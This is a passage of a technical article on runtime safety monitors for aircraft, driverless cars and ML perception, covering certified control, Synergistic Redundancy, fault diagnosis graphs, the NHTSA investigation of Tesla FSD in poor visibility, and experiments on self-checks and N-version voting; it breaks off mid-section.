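In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night after its pilot reported a computer malfunction that left him unable to see his flight path or determine his altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and Taiwan then asked for faster installation, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Auto GCAS is meant for pilots who have lost track of the ground, but it could have worked on that flight only if it did not need data from the broken computer.

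Adding another safety property to such a system takes more than another rule, because an aircraft that dives to avoid another one may hit the ground. AFRL has therefore developed a combined system that accounts for both dangers when choosing a manoeuvre. It performed well in flight tests in 2017, but its introduction stalled because the aircraft had no suitable data link for exchanging their positions. Designers can instead keep the checkers separate and rank the dangers, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft might then avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone.

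### A pedestrian missing from the planner's list

Auto GCAS can rely on a map because mountains don't move. A car has no map of where the pedestrians are, so its checker needs another source of information, and the easiest to use is the doer's own list of objects.

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

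20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

The nearest object on the planner's list is a parked van 80 metres ahead, and the planner keeps the car's speed unchanged. The checker reads the same list, calculates a stopping distance of 43.3 metres and approves the plan because the van is farther away than that. But the perception software has not detected a pedestrian standing in the lane 30 metres ahead, whom the car will reach in 1.5 seconds.

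The checker's formula and arithmetic are right, and an engineer could prove that its code is correct. The planner has also chosen a reasonable path for the road as described by its list. The collision happens because both components share the same omission.

By this stage, a checker with its own view of the road could only reduce the harm. If it reacted at once, the car would travel 10 metres before braking and 20 metres while braking, and would hit the pedestrian at

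√(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 12.6 metres per second

To prevent the collision, it would have had to detect the pedestrian at least 43.3 metres away.

Missed objects have been a factor in real crashes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions that involved automated driving and had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. The review does not claim that these errors were the sole causes.

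A standard Simplex design does not solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues explain that it adds a second controller but usually feeds both controllers the same interpretation of the sensor data. The safety argument then depends on the perception software being correct, although that software may be the hardest part of the car to verify.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Giving the monitor its own, simpler perception software might seem the obvious remedy. Jackson and colleagues considered this and concluded that it would not work for cars, because a monitor needs three properties that a conventional design cannot combine:

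- It is verifiable if it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It is tolerant if it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk.
- It is sensitive if it prevents collisions, and doesn't just soften them, across a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor can have any two of the properties verifiable, sensitive and tolerant. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless things, and the software for that soon becomes too complex to verify.

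The main example is snow. Lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, picks up reflections from snowflakes. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than 10% of the beams hit something close. Heavy snow could make it brake on an empty road, while a motorcycle that blocked only 8% of the beams would not trigger it. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but make the monitor miss larger obstacles. Software that filters out the snowflakes would help with both problems, but then the safety argument would depend on the filter.

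Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to detect when a vehicle ahead is too close. On this account, it is useful but not sensitive, because it may brake too late to avoid the collision.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, falls short on verifiability. It is a set of rules for each road user, chosen so that no collision occurs if everyone follows them. For one car behind another, the minimum gap is

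v₁t + ½pt² + (v₁ + pt)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ the speed of the front car and t the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to p. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with t = 0.5, p = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the gap is

10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres

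A short program can check this formula, and researchers have examined the rules formally. But the speeds and positions come from the car's full perception system. If that system misses the car in front, RSS has no gap to calculate. The perception system's sophistication allows RSS to be tolerant and sensitive, but it is also why Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify that system. They still consider the RSS rules valuable and suggest including them in their own scheme.

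Their argument about the three properties is a judgement about current perception methods, not a mathematical proof. A simple algorithm that reliably recognised obstacles in all weather would refute it.

### Certificates for lidar and lane data

In the design that Jackson and colleagues call certified control, the doer must prove to the monitor that each action is safe. It submits a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors digitally sign their readings, so the doer can choose which to include but cannot alter or invent them.

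For driving straight ahead, the evidence consists of lidar points. Each point shows that nothing blocked the laser beam between the car and the place where it was reflected. If enough beams reach far enough, and they cover the whole lane, there is no room for a large obstacle. The monitor makes three checks:

1. Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
2. Spread: the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from top to bottom.
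3. Density: no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

In the pedestrian example, the monitor can reject the action without recognising the pedestrian. The doer needs points at least 43.3 metres away across the whole lane, but a pedestrian 30 metres away blocks some of the beams. The certificate fails the distance check if the doer includes the points where those beams hit the pedestrian, and it fails the density check if the doer omits them, because that leaves a person-sized gap.

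Snowflakes are small and scattered, so the doer can filter them out and still have enough points to fill the lane. The filter can be arbitrarily complicated because the monitor does not rely on it being correct. If the filter wrongly removes a real obstacle, it leaves a hole in the points covering the lane.

#### Tests on a model car

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth scale car with a lidar unit. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates when the road ahead was clear. They then used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and changed the doer so that it mistakenly filtered out thin obstacles. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificates.

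The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the part of the doer that prepared the certificates had 2,162, most of them in two general-purpose libraries. The group proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out the checks correctly. They also used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 lidar points, that a passing certificate rules out any obstacle taller and wider than the permitted gaps.

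These tests show that the method can work, but they do not measure how often it would fail on a road. The model car could not measure its speed accurately, so the monitor always used the maximum speed to calculate the stopping distance.

The lidar certificate relies on lane edges that it does not check, so the group designed two more certificates to check them. In the first, the doer submits a camera image with the lane lines it reports finding, and the monitor checks those lines against the image. The second adds lidar data to confirm that the lines lie on the ground, which could reveal that a reported line is actually the edge of a barrier. Both ran on the model car, but the group had not yet formally verified the code for either certificate.

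#### Remaining gaps

A tall, thin pole or a sloping one can fit between the lidar points. The monitor also treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size. Each certificate covers only the lane at a single moment, so it does not rule out a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

A fault in the doer can also prevent it from producing a good certificate when the road is clear, and the monitor will then stop the car unnecessarily. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede that this is harder to defend when stopping is risky. The method also requires a doer that can justify its actions with evidence, and a single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do so.

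### Synergistic Redundancy and one class of fault

Bansal and colleagues gave the monitor its own simple perception, an approach the certified control group had rejected. To make this manageable, they narrowed the task, so their Synergistic Redundancy architecture (2022) guarantees protection only against a failure to detect that an obstacle exists.

The doer is a complete self-driving program called the mission layer. A separate safety layer uses an older geometric method, without machine learning, to separate obstacles from the ground in the lidar data. It doesn't classify the obstacles, because a car can avoid an object without identifying it. The safety layer compares its obstacles with the mission layer's list. If one is missing from the list and the car might hit it, the safety layer brakes hard. If the missing obstacle poses no danger, the safety layer only reports it to the mission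 layer. Other monitors work inside the perception software.

The guarantee rests on an analysis of when the geometric method is certain to find an obstacle. For the lidar in their simulation, an obstacle x metres away must have a height in metres of at least

0.037x − 0.034

The obstacle must also be wider than the spacing between the laser beams, and not so close to the car that other sensors have to take over. Rearranging the formula gives a safe speed. An object 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car, is certain to be detected at 21.2 metres. The car can stop within that distance from 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour, assuming a safety margin of 0.1 metres, a delay of 0.01 seconds and braking of 7.5 metres per second squared.

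In the pedestrian example, the formula guarantees that the safety layer will detect an adult 1.7 metres tall at 46.9 metres, just in time for the car to stop from 20 metres per second. For a child 1.2 metres tall, the guaranteed distance is only 33.4 metres. The car would have to slow to about 17 metres per second for the guarantee to cover that child.

#### Results in simulation

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 metres away, at 5 to 40 metres per second, and ran each combination ten times. To imitate a missed obstacle, they made the safety layer treat the vehicle as missing from the mission layer's list. At speeds up to 17.71 metres per second, the results matched those of a car that braked fully from the first moment, which is the best that braking could achieve. Above that speed, the car sometimes stopped in time, but this was not guaranteed.

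The faults were artificial, so the simulation tested the response to a missed obstacle, not how often perception software misses one. The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds was also too short for the worst case, in which the safety layer's calculations took about 0.05 seconds. Using that figure lowers the safe speed only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. Both layers ran on the same computer, and the group left isolating them for later.

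Weather matters more, because haze and fog absorb the laser light and shorten its range. By the group's estimates of this absorption, a lidar that reaches 100 metres in clear air reaches 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. The safe speed then falls to about 12 metres per second in haze and below 4 in fog. The simple monitor has to impose these limits to keep its guarantee. This partly supports the argument of Jackson and colleagues, since a car that has to drive this slowly in fog is safe but not very tolerant.

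The safety layer also does not override the mission layer once the mission layer has detected the obstacle, even if a collision is imminent. If a deer jumps in front of the car, the safety layer brakes until the mission layer detects the deer, then releases the brakes because it cannot determine whether hitting the deer is better than swerving into another vehicle. The safety of that choice depends entirely on the mission layer's planning, which nobody has verified.

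## Monitors on machine-learned perception

The safety layer in Synergistic Redundancy can check for missed obstacles because geometry determines whether an object in the lidar data stands above the road. Most perception outputs have no such test. A monitor would need a rule to decide whether a neural network has correctly labeled a shape as a cyclist or a traffic light as green, and nobody has written one that works for every image.

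Engineers train a perception network by showing it many labelled images and adjusting its weights until its answers mostly match the labels, so it has examples instead of a written specification. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on monitoring such networks, lists the lack of a specification as one of four obstacles to assuring their safety. The others are that engineers cannot easily trace how a network reached an answer, that images vary too much for anyone to test every condition in advance, and that a network can be wrong with high confidence. Because of this last obstacle, a monitor cannot rely on the network's own confidence score alone to identify mistakes.

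A monitor that could always work out the right label could replace the network. Designers therefore build monitors to check properties that are easier to measure and tend to accompany a right label, such as whether an image resembles the training data, whether several modules agree, or whether the cameras have a clear view.

### Familiar images with wrong answers

An image is "out of distribution" if it differs in kind from the images used to train the network. To detect such images, a monitor might take the list of numbers that the network computes partway through processing each image, measure how far it is from the lists for the training images, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a set limit. Other detectors examine the raw image or the network's output.

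An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong answer, and a familiar one does not always lead to a right answer. Suppose that a car's network classifies 10,000 images with these results:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| **Unfamiliar image** | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,660 | 340 | 10,000 |

Suppose also that the detector is perfect at its own task and flags exactly the 500 unfamiliar images. It catches 150 of the 340 wrong answers, or 44%. It misses the other 190 because those images look ordinary. Of its 500 alarms, 350, or 70%, are for images the network classified correctly.

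The counts are invented, but every kind of case occurs. Ferreira and colleagues cite a best score of about 91% on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification whose test images come from the same source as its training images. The remaining 9% are familiar images with wrong answers. Their example of an unfamiliar image with a wrong answer is a dog crossing the road, shown to a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network has to label the dog as something else. A pedestrian in a winter coat may be unfamiliar to a network trained on summer images, and the network may or may not detect her.

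Guérin and several of the survey's other authors had already made this argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). As Ferreira and colleagues summarise it, much of the research on monitoring neural networks focuses on detecting unfamiliar data, although some unfamiliar data are safe and some familiar data are dangerous. "Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, since nothing determines how different an image must be to count. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers.

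The choice of score can change which monitor looks better. Imagine a second monitor that flags 400 of the 10,000 images:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar, flagged** | 50 | 150 |
| **Unfamiliar, flagged** | 80 | 120 |

This monitor is poor at detecting unfamiliar images. It finds only 200 of the 500 and also flags 200 familiar ones. But it catches 270 of the 340 wrong answers and raises 130 needless alarms, while the "perfect" detector catches 150 and raises 350. A developer who chose the one that better recognises unfamiliar images would therefore choose the less useful one.

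Scoring a monitor by how well it detects wrong answers requires knowing the right ones. Developers have the right answers for labelled test images but not for images from the road, so the score is only reliable if the two sets of images are similar. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want developers to test a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, since a monitor that detects errors well in snow may do badly with unusual objects. The title of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) suggests that criticism of the field has continued.

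Familiarity is still useful evidence. In the first table, the network is wrong on 30% of unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones, so an error is 15 times as likely when there is an alarm. Deciding how the car should respond to an alarm is harder. If the network has no category for dogs, analysing the image again will not produce the right label, and Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on getting a better answer. The car could slow down, but braking for every alarm would make it unusable, because at ten images a second, 500 alarms in 10,000 images would average one every two seconds.

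### Modules that test one another

A self-driving car usually has several modules that detect obstacles from different sensors, and a monitor can compare their results. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapted a theory that Preparata, Metze and Chien had developed for groups of computer processors. In that theory, processors doing the same calculation test one another by comparing results. A healthy processor always gives a correct verdict on the one it tests, but a faulty processor may give any verdict. The task is to work out from the verdicts alone which processors are faulty.

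With two processors and one fault, this is impossible. Each may report that the other is wrong, and nothing in the verdicts favours either. The same problem arises with any even split. If 2t processors form two groups of t, and each group passes its own members and fails the others, then either group could be the faulty one. To identify up to t faulty processors, the system therefore needs at least

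2t + 1 processors

so that the healthy ones are always in the majority. This is necessary but not sufficient. At least t others must also test each processor, and there is a further condition that the tests connect the processors well enough.

Antonante and his colleagues draw a diagnostic graph, in which each module is a point with an arrow to every module it tests. Three modules with three tests are enough to identify one fault. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and a parked van at 80, suppose the camera module misses the pedestrian and reports the nearest obstacle at 80 metres. The lidar module reports 30 metres and the radar module 31. A test passes if the two modules' distances are within 2 metres of each other.

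| Test | Result | Expected if only the camera is wrong | Expected if only the lidar is wrong | Expected if only the radar is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tests lidar | Fail | Either | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar tests radar | Pass | Pass | Either | Fail |
| Radar tests camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Either |

Only a wrong camera module fits all three results, so the monitor can tell the car to ignore it and brake for the pedestrian.

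Now suppose that the pedestrian has fallen and is lying in the road. Engineers trained the camera and lidar software mostly on people standing up, so both modules miss her and report 80 metres, while the radar reports 30. The camera's test of the lidar passes and the other two tests fail, which is the same pattern a faulty radar would produce. The monitor therefore identifies the radar as faulty, although it is the only module that is right, much as the computers on the A340 test flight of 1991 rejected the good sensor. The theorem still holds, because it applies only when at most one of the three modules is faulty, and here two are. If the radar software also discards her as clutter, all three modules report 80 metres and every test passes.

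A cautious designer could have the car slow down whenever any test fails, without identifying the faulty module. That would protect the fallen pedestrian when the radar detects her, but the car would also slow down for every radar error. It would not help when all three modules make the same mistake. The safety that agreement provides therefore depends on how often modules fail together, which the 2t + 1 rule does not specify.

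#### Tests between different modules and over time

Perception modules do not all do the same calculation, so Antonante and colleagues had to extend the theory. They describe four kinds of test:

- A module checks that an input is within a permitted range, such as a plausible acceleration.
- It compares the results of different modules, such as the obstacles found by camera and lidar.
- A module that combines several estimates compares the combined result with each of them.
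- It compares results from different moments, because cars and pedestrians can move only so fast.

For a car that never exceeds 40 metres per second, two GPS positions taken a tenth of a second apart should differ by at most 4 metres. A jump of 50 metres would reveal an error without a second sensor. But the delivery robot's frozen camera would pass this kind of test, because objects in a frozen picture never jump. To detect that fault, the monitor would have to compare the camera's images with other evidence, such as whether the wheels are still turning.

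The diagnostic graph has a separate point for each run of each module, so it can include tests over time. Antonante and colleagues prove that adding tests to a fixed set of points never reduces the number of faults a monitor can identify, and they found that well-designed tests over longer periods increased that number. This mostly helps with brief faults. Three modules that each run twice make six points, and the majority rule then allows up to two faults. A camera module that is wrong in both runs accounts for both. If two of the three modules stay wrong throughout, more runs don't help, because faulty points always outnumber healthy ones.

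#### Simulated crashes

In 2020, a Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit an overturned truck in Taiwan that it had failed to detect. Antonante and colleagues recreated the scene in a driving simulator with Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source self-driving program, and Apollo crashed too. Their monitor detected this failure and others in scenes at night and in bad weather. It also correctly identified the faulty modules whenever the graph had enough redundancy. The calculation took less than 5 milliseconds on a single processor core, less time than a car at 20 metres per second takes to travel 10 centimetres.

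Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2023), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, extended this work with three ways to interpret the test results. One finds the smallest set of faults that would explain them, another calculates probabilities, and a third trains a neural network to predict the faults. In the simulator, some of these methods were more accurate than common alternatives. They gave enough warning to stop the car before a collision in realistic scenes, and usually took less than 5 milliseconds.

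These experiments are good evidence that a monitor can do the comparison quickly enough to be useful. They are weaker evidence about how many mistakes it would catch on the road, because the researchers chose which failures to recreate. Looking for the smallest explanation also relies on the assumption that shared errors are rarer than single ones. A monitor that is itself a trained network has no full specification, so its developers have moved part of the original problem into the monitor.

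This approach avoids one of the mistakes in the driverless-vehicle argument. Antonante and colleagues count a wrong prediction as a fault even when the network has run correctly on sound hardware, and their monitor checks modules by their outputs. Its weakness is that it compares those outputs with one another and not directly with the road.

### Assumptions behind a proof

Engineers sometimes prove that a vehicle is safe by assuming that its perception works. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring this and similar assumptions while the vehicle operates. Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the seabed. One neural network detects obstacles in images from a forward-facing sonar, another uses images from a side-facing sonar to measure the pipeline's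 distance and direction, and a third steers the vehicle.

Before the mission, software calculates every state the vehicle could reach and proves that it will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The network that tracks the pipeline was too complicated to include in this calculation, so the engineers assumed that its measurements were accurate to within a fixed error. The proof contains no mistakes, but it may no longer apply if dust clouds the water or a strong current pushes the vehicle sideways.

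Not every assumption matters at every moment. Following the explanation that Ruchkin and colleagues give, the proof depends on these:

| Assumption | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | Needed | Needed |
| It responds to commands as the model predicts | Needed | Needed |
| The pipeline measurements are accurate enough | Needed | Needed |
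| The measured distance to the obstacle is accurate enough | Not needed | Needed |
| The detector has not missed an obstacle | Needed | Not needed |
| The detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | Not needed | Needed |

The logical formula in their paper swaps the last two rows of the table, presumably by mistake. A monitor built from the formula would check for false obstacles when none had been detected, and would not check whether the vehicle was about to hit a real one. Even the corrected table seems to assume there is only one obstacle at a time, since a vehicle steering around one rock could still fail to detect another.

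Each assumption gets its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds. Combining these estimates takes some care. Suppose that no obstacle has appeared and that the monitor for each of the four relevant assumptions gives 95%. If the assumptions fail independently, the probability that all four hold is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

If the assumptions only ever fail together, the probability that they all hold is 95%, and if they never fail together, it is 80%. Murky water could spoil several sonar measurements at once, so Ruchkin and colleagues want the calculation to account for such connections. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, because a vehicle can violate an assumption and still come to no harm.

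An alarm from such a monitor is more informative than an alarm about an unfamiliar image because it identifies a particular step in a particular proof. However, some of the assumptions involve quantities that the vehicle cannot observe directly. To check the obstacle detector's distance, the monitor would need the true distance, but it has only the sonar. It must instead estimate how far to trust the detector, for example from the detector's own confidence, corrected for overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues wrote a position paper and had not yet tested the whole scheme or settled how the vehicle should respond when confidence falls.

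### Tesla's cameras and the US investigation

Fog, dust and low sun can obscure the view from a car's cameras. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. It steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to watch the road. When Tesla began to stop using radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection" system that should recognise when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. This system checks the condition of the camera input, so a pass does not show that FSD has found every vehicle in its path.

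NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD driving system on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which records the findings of the first stage, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or warned the driver only immediately before the collision. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

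A late warning can be nearly as bad as none. Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, and that the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car needs

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 45 + 75 = 120 metres

to stop, so the warning must come at least 4 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. A driver who has been relying on the system may need longer than 1.5 seconds to understand what is wrong. By the time the car is close enough for the trouble to be obvious, the warning is no longer useful.

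The nine crashes show that the detector can fail, but not how often, because NHTSA selected cases in which visibility was poor and a crash occurred. Nobody has published how many times the system warned a driver in time. NHTSA also says that such crashes may be under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

#### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a technique called "direct photon counting" removes the loss of vision caused by glare. When NHTSA finished the first stage, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and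 it planned to find out in the next stage (NHTSA, 2026).

Outsiders cannot assess much of Tesla's case, because the company has asked NHTSA to keep many of its answers confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that one response has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers marked information about eight of the reported incidents. Companies often have legitimate reasons to protect technical data, but these requests leave the regulator's account as the main public evidence.

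#### What the regulator asked next

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how often the detector correctly recognised poor visibility, how often it missed it and how often it raised a false alarm, which are the figures needed to judge the detector. It also asks how many of the training and test images showed fog, glare or dust, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

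Several requests concern the balance between missed dangers and needless interventions. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the detector miss more. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. There could be a good reason, since drivers may learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but a yellow alert with no chime is easier to miss, and the driver is the only fallback.

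For that reason, NHTSA is also investigating what drivers believe about the system. It suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that FSD could no longer handle the conditions or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla to explain public statements such as its post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believed this would have less reason to take over in fog.

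Tesla also uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Digital Trends, citing Tesla's manual, reports that this monitoring will not activate in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses that hide the eyes. Low sun can dazzle the outside cameras, and drivers are most likely to put on sunglasses in the same conditions, so the outside cameras and the driver monitoring could fail at the same time.

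A perfect visibility detector would fix only part of the problem. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish a degraded picture from a clear picture of something unusual, such as an overturned truck. Better image processing or a backup sensor can help with the first, but they do not expect either to solve the second. In clear weather, the visibility check would rightly pass, but the network could still fail to recognise the truck. Conversely, FSD sometimes detects a car correctly through light haze, and a warning would be unnecessary.

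#### Status in late 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about photon counting, driver alerts and false braking. Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way that autumn, in a report on a Tesla that had struck a patrol car in California on 13 October. The Tesla's driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

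NHTSA calls the problem an "alleged defect" and has not ordered a recall over it. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. The agency then usually either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

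## Two experiments on what checkers catch

The figures NHTSA has requested from Tesla are hard to obtain on public roads, because nobody has a complete list of the dangers that a monitor missed. Researchers can instead test checks on programs with known faults, or on simulated crashes that they can replay.

### Self-checks by 24 programmers

A self-check is code in a program that tests the program's results as it runs. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha and colleagues had 24 programmers add self-checks to eight existing programs, with three programmers working separately on each.

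The programs came from a 1986 experiment in which 27 students at two universities independently wrote the same software. It read a set of radar points, tested 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers had run every version on a million random inputs and compared its output with a reference program's, so they already knew of many faults.

Each programmer first wrote checks from the requirements alone, then read the program and added more. Leveson and colleagues found that the checks based on the requirements were less effective by themselves than combined with those based on the code. This is probably because a programmer who has read the code can see which steps are error-prone, such as a division that fails when three points lie in a line.

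Most of the checks never detected an error, and together they missed most of the known faults. The programmers also differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks tested the right thing in the wrong place, like the range test on the Qantas aircraft, which ran before the fault arose. Many others reported errors that did not exist, and some programmers introduced new faults while adding their checks.

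The comparison with voting was more favourable to the self-checks. In voting, several versions of a program process the same input and the system takes the majority's answer. The self-checks found some faults that comparing 28 versions on a million inputs had missed. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to a self-check's ability to examine a program's intermediate results, whereas voting compares only the final ones.

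A mistake in some newer versions of the same program shows how this can happen. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found that many versions went wrong when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

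If the program has to decide whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 3, both calculations give the answer no. The final output is correct, so voting finds nothing. If the limit is 6, the faulty program wrongly answers no. A self-check on the radius could catch the mistake in both cases, because the smallest circle around three points never has a radius larger than the longest distance between two of them divided by √3:

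10 / √3 ≈ 5.8

A radius of 13 is therefore impossible. But the programmer has to think of this rule, and one who had confused the two circles might make the same mistake in the check.

The 1990 experiment is good evidence that competent people can write many checks and still miss faults, but weaker evidence of how many faults a professional team would miss. The software was small and written by students, and individuals wrote the self-checks without basing them on a hazard analysis. The set of known faults also favoured comparison between programs, because the researchers had used that method to find them. Shimeall and Leveson's *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (1991) was broader, comparing run-time checks and voting with testing, code reading and automatic code analysis.

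### Voting among programs written by AI

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested voting but not self-checks. They asked 23 models for the missile program in each of three programming languages, for a total of 69 versions. Of these, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs and went on to the full test of a million inputs.

Voting relies on different versions making different mistakes. If the 48 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but the actual number was 429. The blog post *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (Shape of Code, 2026) gives an expected 127 and an actual 1,255 for the students' programs. It suggests that the error rate may have been higher in 1986 because the programmers were students, since later studies with human programmers had much lower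 rates.

Ron and colleagues then simulated voting with every group of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three failed on 131. 68% of the groups never failed. The researchers conclude that voting is useful even though the programs share faults.

The averages hide which faults voting removed. One program failed 10,469 times, and this program alone contributes 218 of the 387. Voting deals easily with such an outlier because the other two programs outvote it. Another 18 programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times, many of them on exactly the same inputs, and no group of three failed on more than 419. Suppose that all 18 share a fault that shows up on those 419 inputs. A random group of three contains at least two of the 18 about 31.3% of the time, so the average number of failures should be

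0.313 × 419 ≈ 131

This matches the measured average, so one shared fault probably caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being among the 18. Running three programs instead of one is only a small improvement, because the chance of a wrong majority is still 31.3%.

### Checks on thousands of contest programs

Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, drew on a programming contest website with more than 2.5 million programs written to over 1,500 specifications, a much larger sample than the 24 volunteers provided. The thesis found that run-time checks reduce the probability of failure, but much less consistently than pairing two independently written programs. It describes whether a check matches the faults programmers make as "fairly random".

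In one contest problem, for example, a program receives two whole numbers and must find the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. Each sequence is made by repeatedly halving the current number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 3 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, a sequence of eight numbers.

Many contestants assumed that the smaller number would come first. When it came second, their programs skipped the calculation and returned a starting value. This value was 0 in 3,585 programs, about 26% of those analysed, and 1 in others. A check that the answer is at least 1 would catch the programs that returned 0 but miss those that returned 1, although both groups made the same mistake. Whoever wrote the check could not have known which starting value a programmer would choose.

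The contest data also provide evidence on whether checks become less useful as programs improve. The earlier *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005) reported that checks were most effective for unreliable programs and brought relatively little benefit to more reliable ones. The 2008 thesis concluded instead that checks work equally well for both and do negligible harm. It advises leaving them in place when a program seems finished. Van der Meulen calls for further confirmation because this result rests on a small set of experiments. The programs were also short, usually between a few dozen and a few hundred lines.

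### A learned driver and a fixed monitor

This question matters in practice for driving systems that learn, because developers may retrain the doer many times without changing the checker. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested what then happens to the checker's coverage. Coverage here means the share of the doer's would-be crashes that the checker prevents. Unlike property coverage and diagnostic coverage, it depends on which dangerous situations actually arise.

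The doer was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The checker was a program with no machine learning. It used lidar, which the doer did not, and compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle. If the car came too close to stop in time, the checker applied the brakes.

The group saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips. The trips combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The default level had 15 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and the others doubled the vehicles, the pedestrians or both.

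Each test had two parts:

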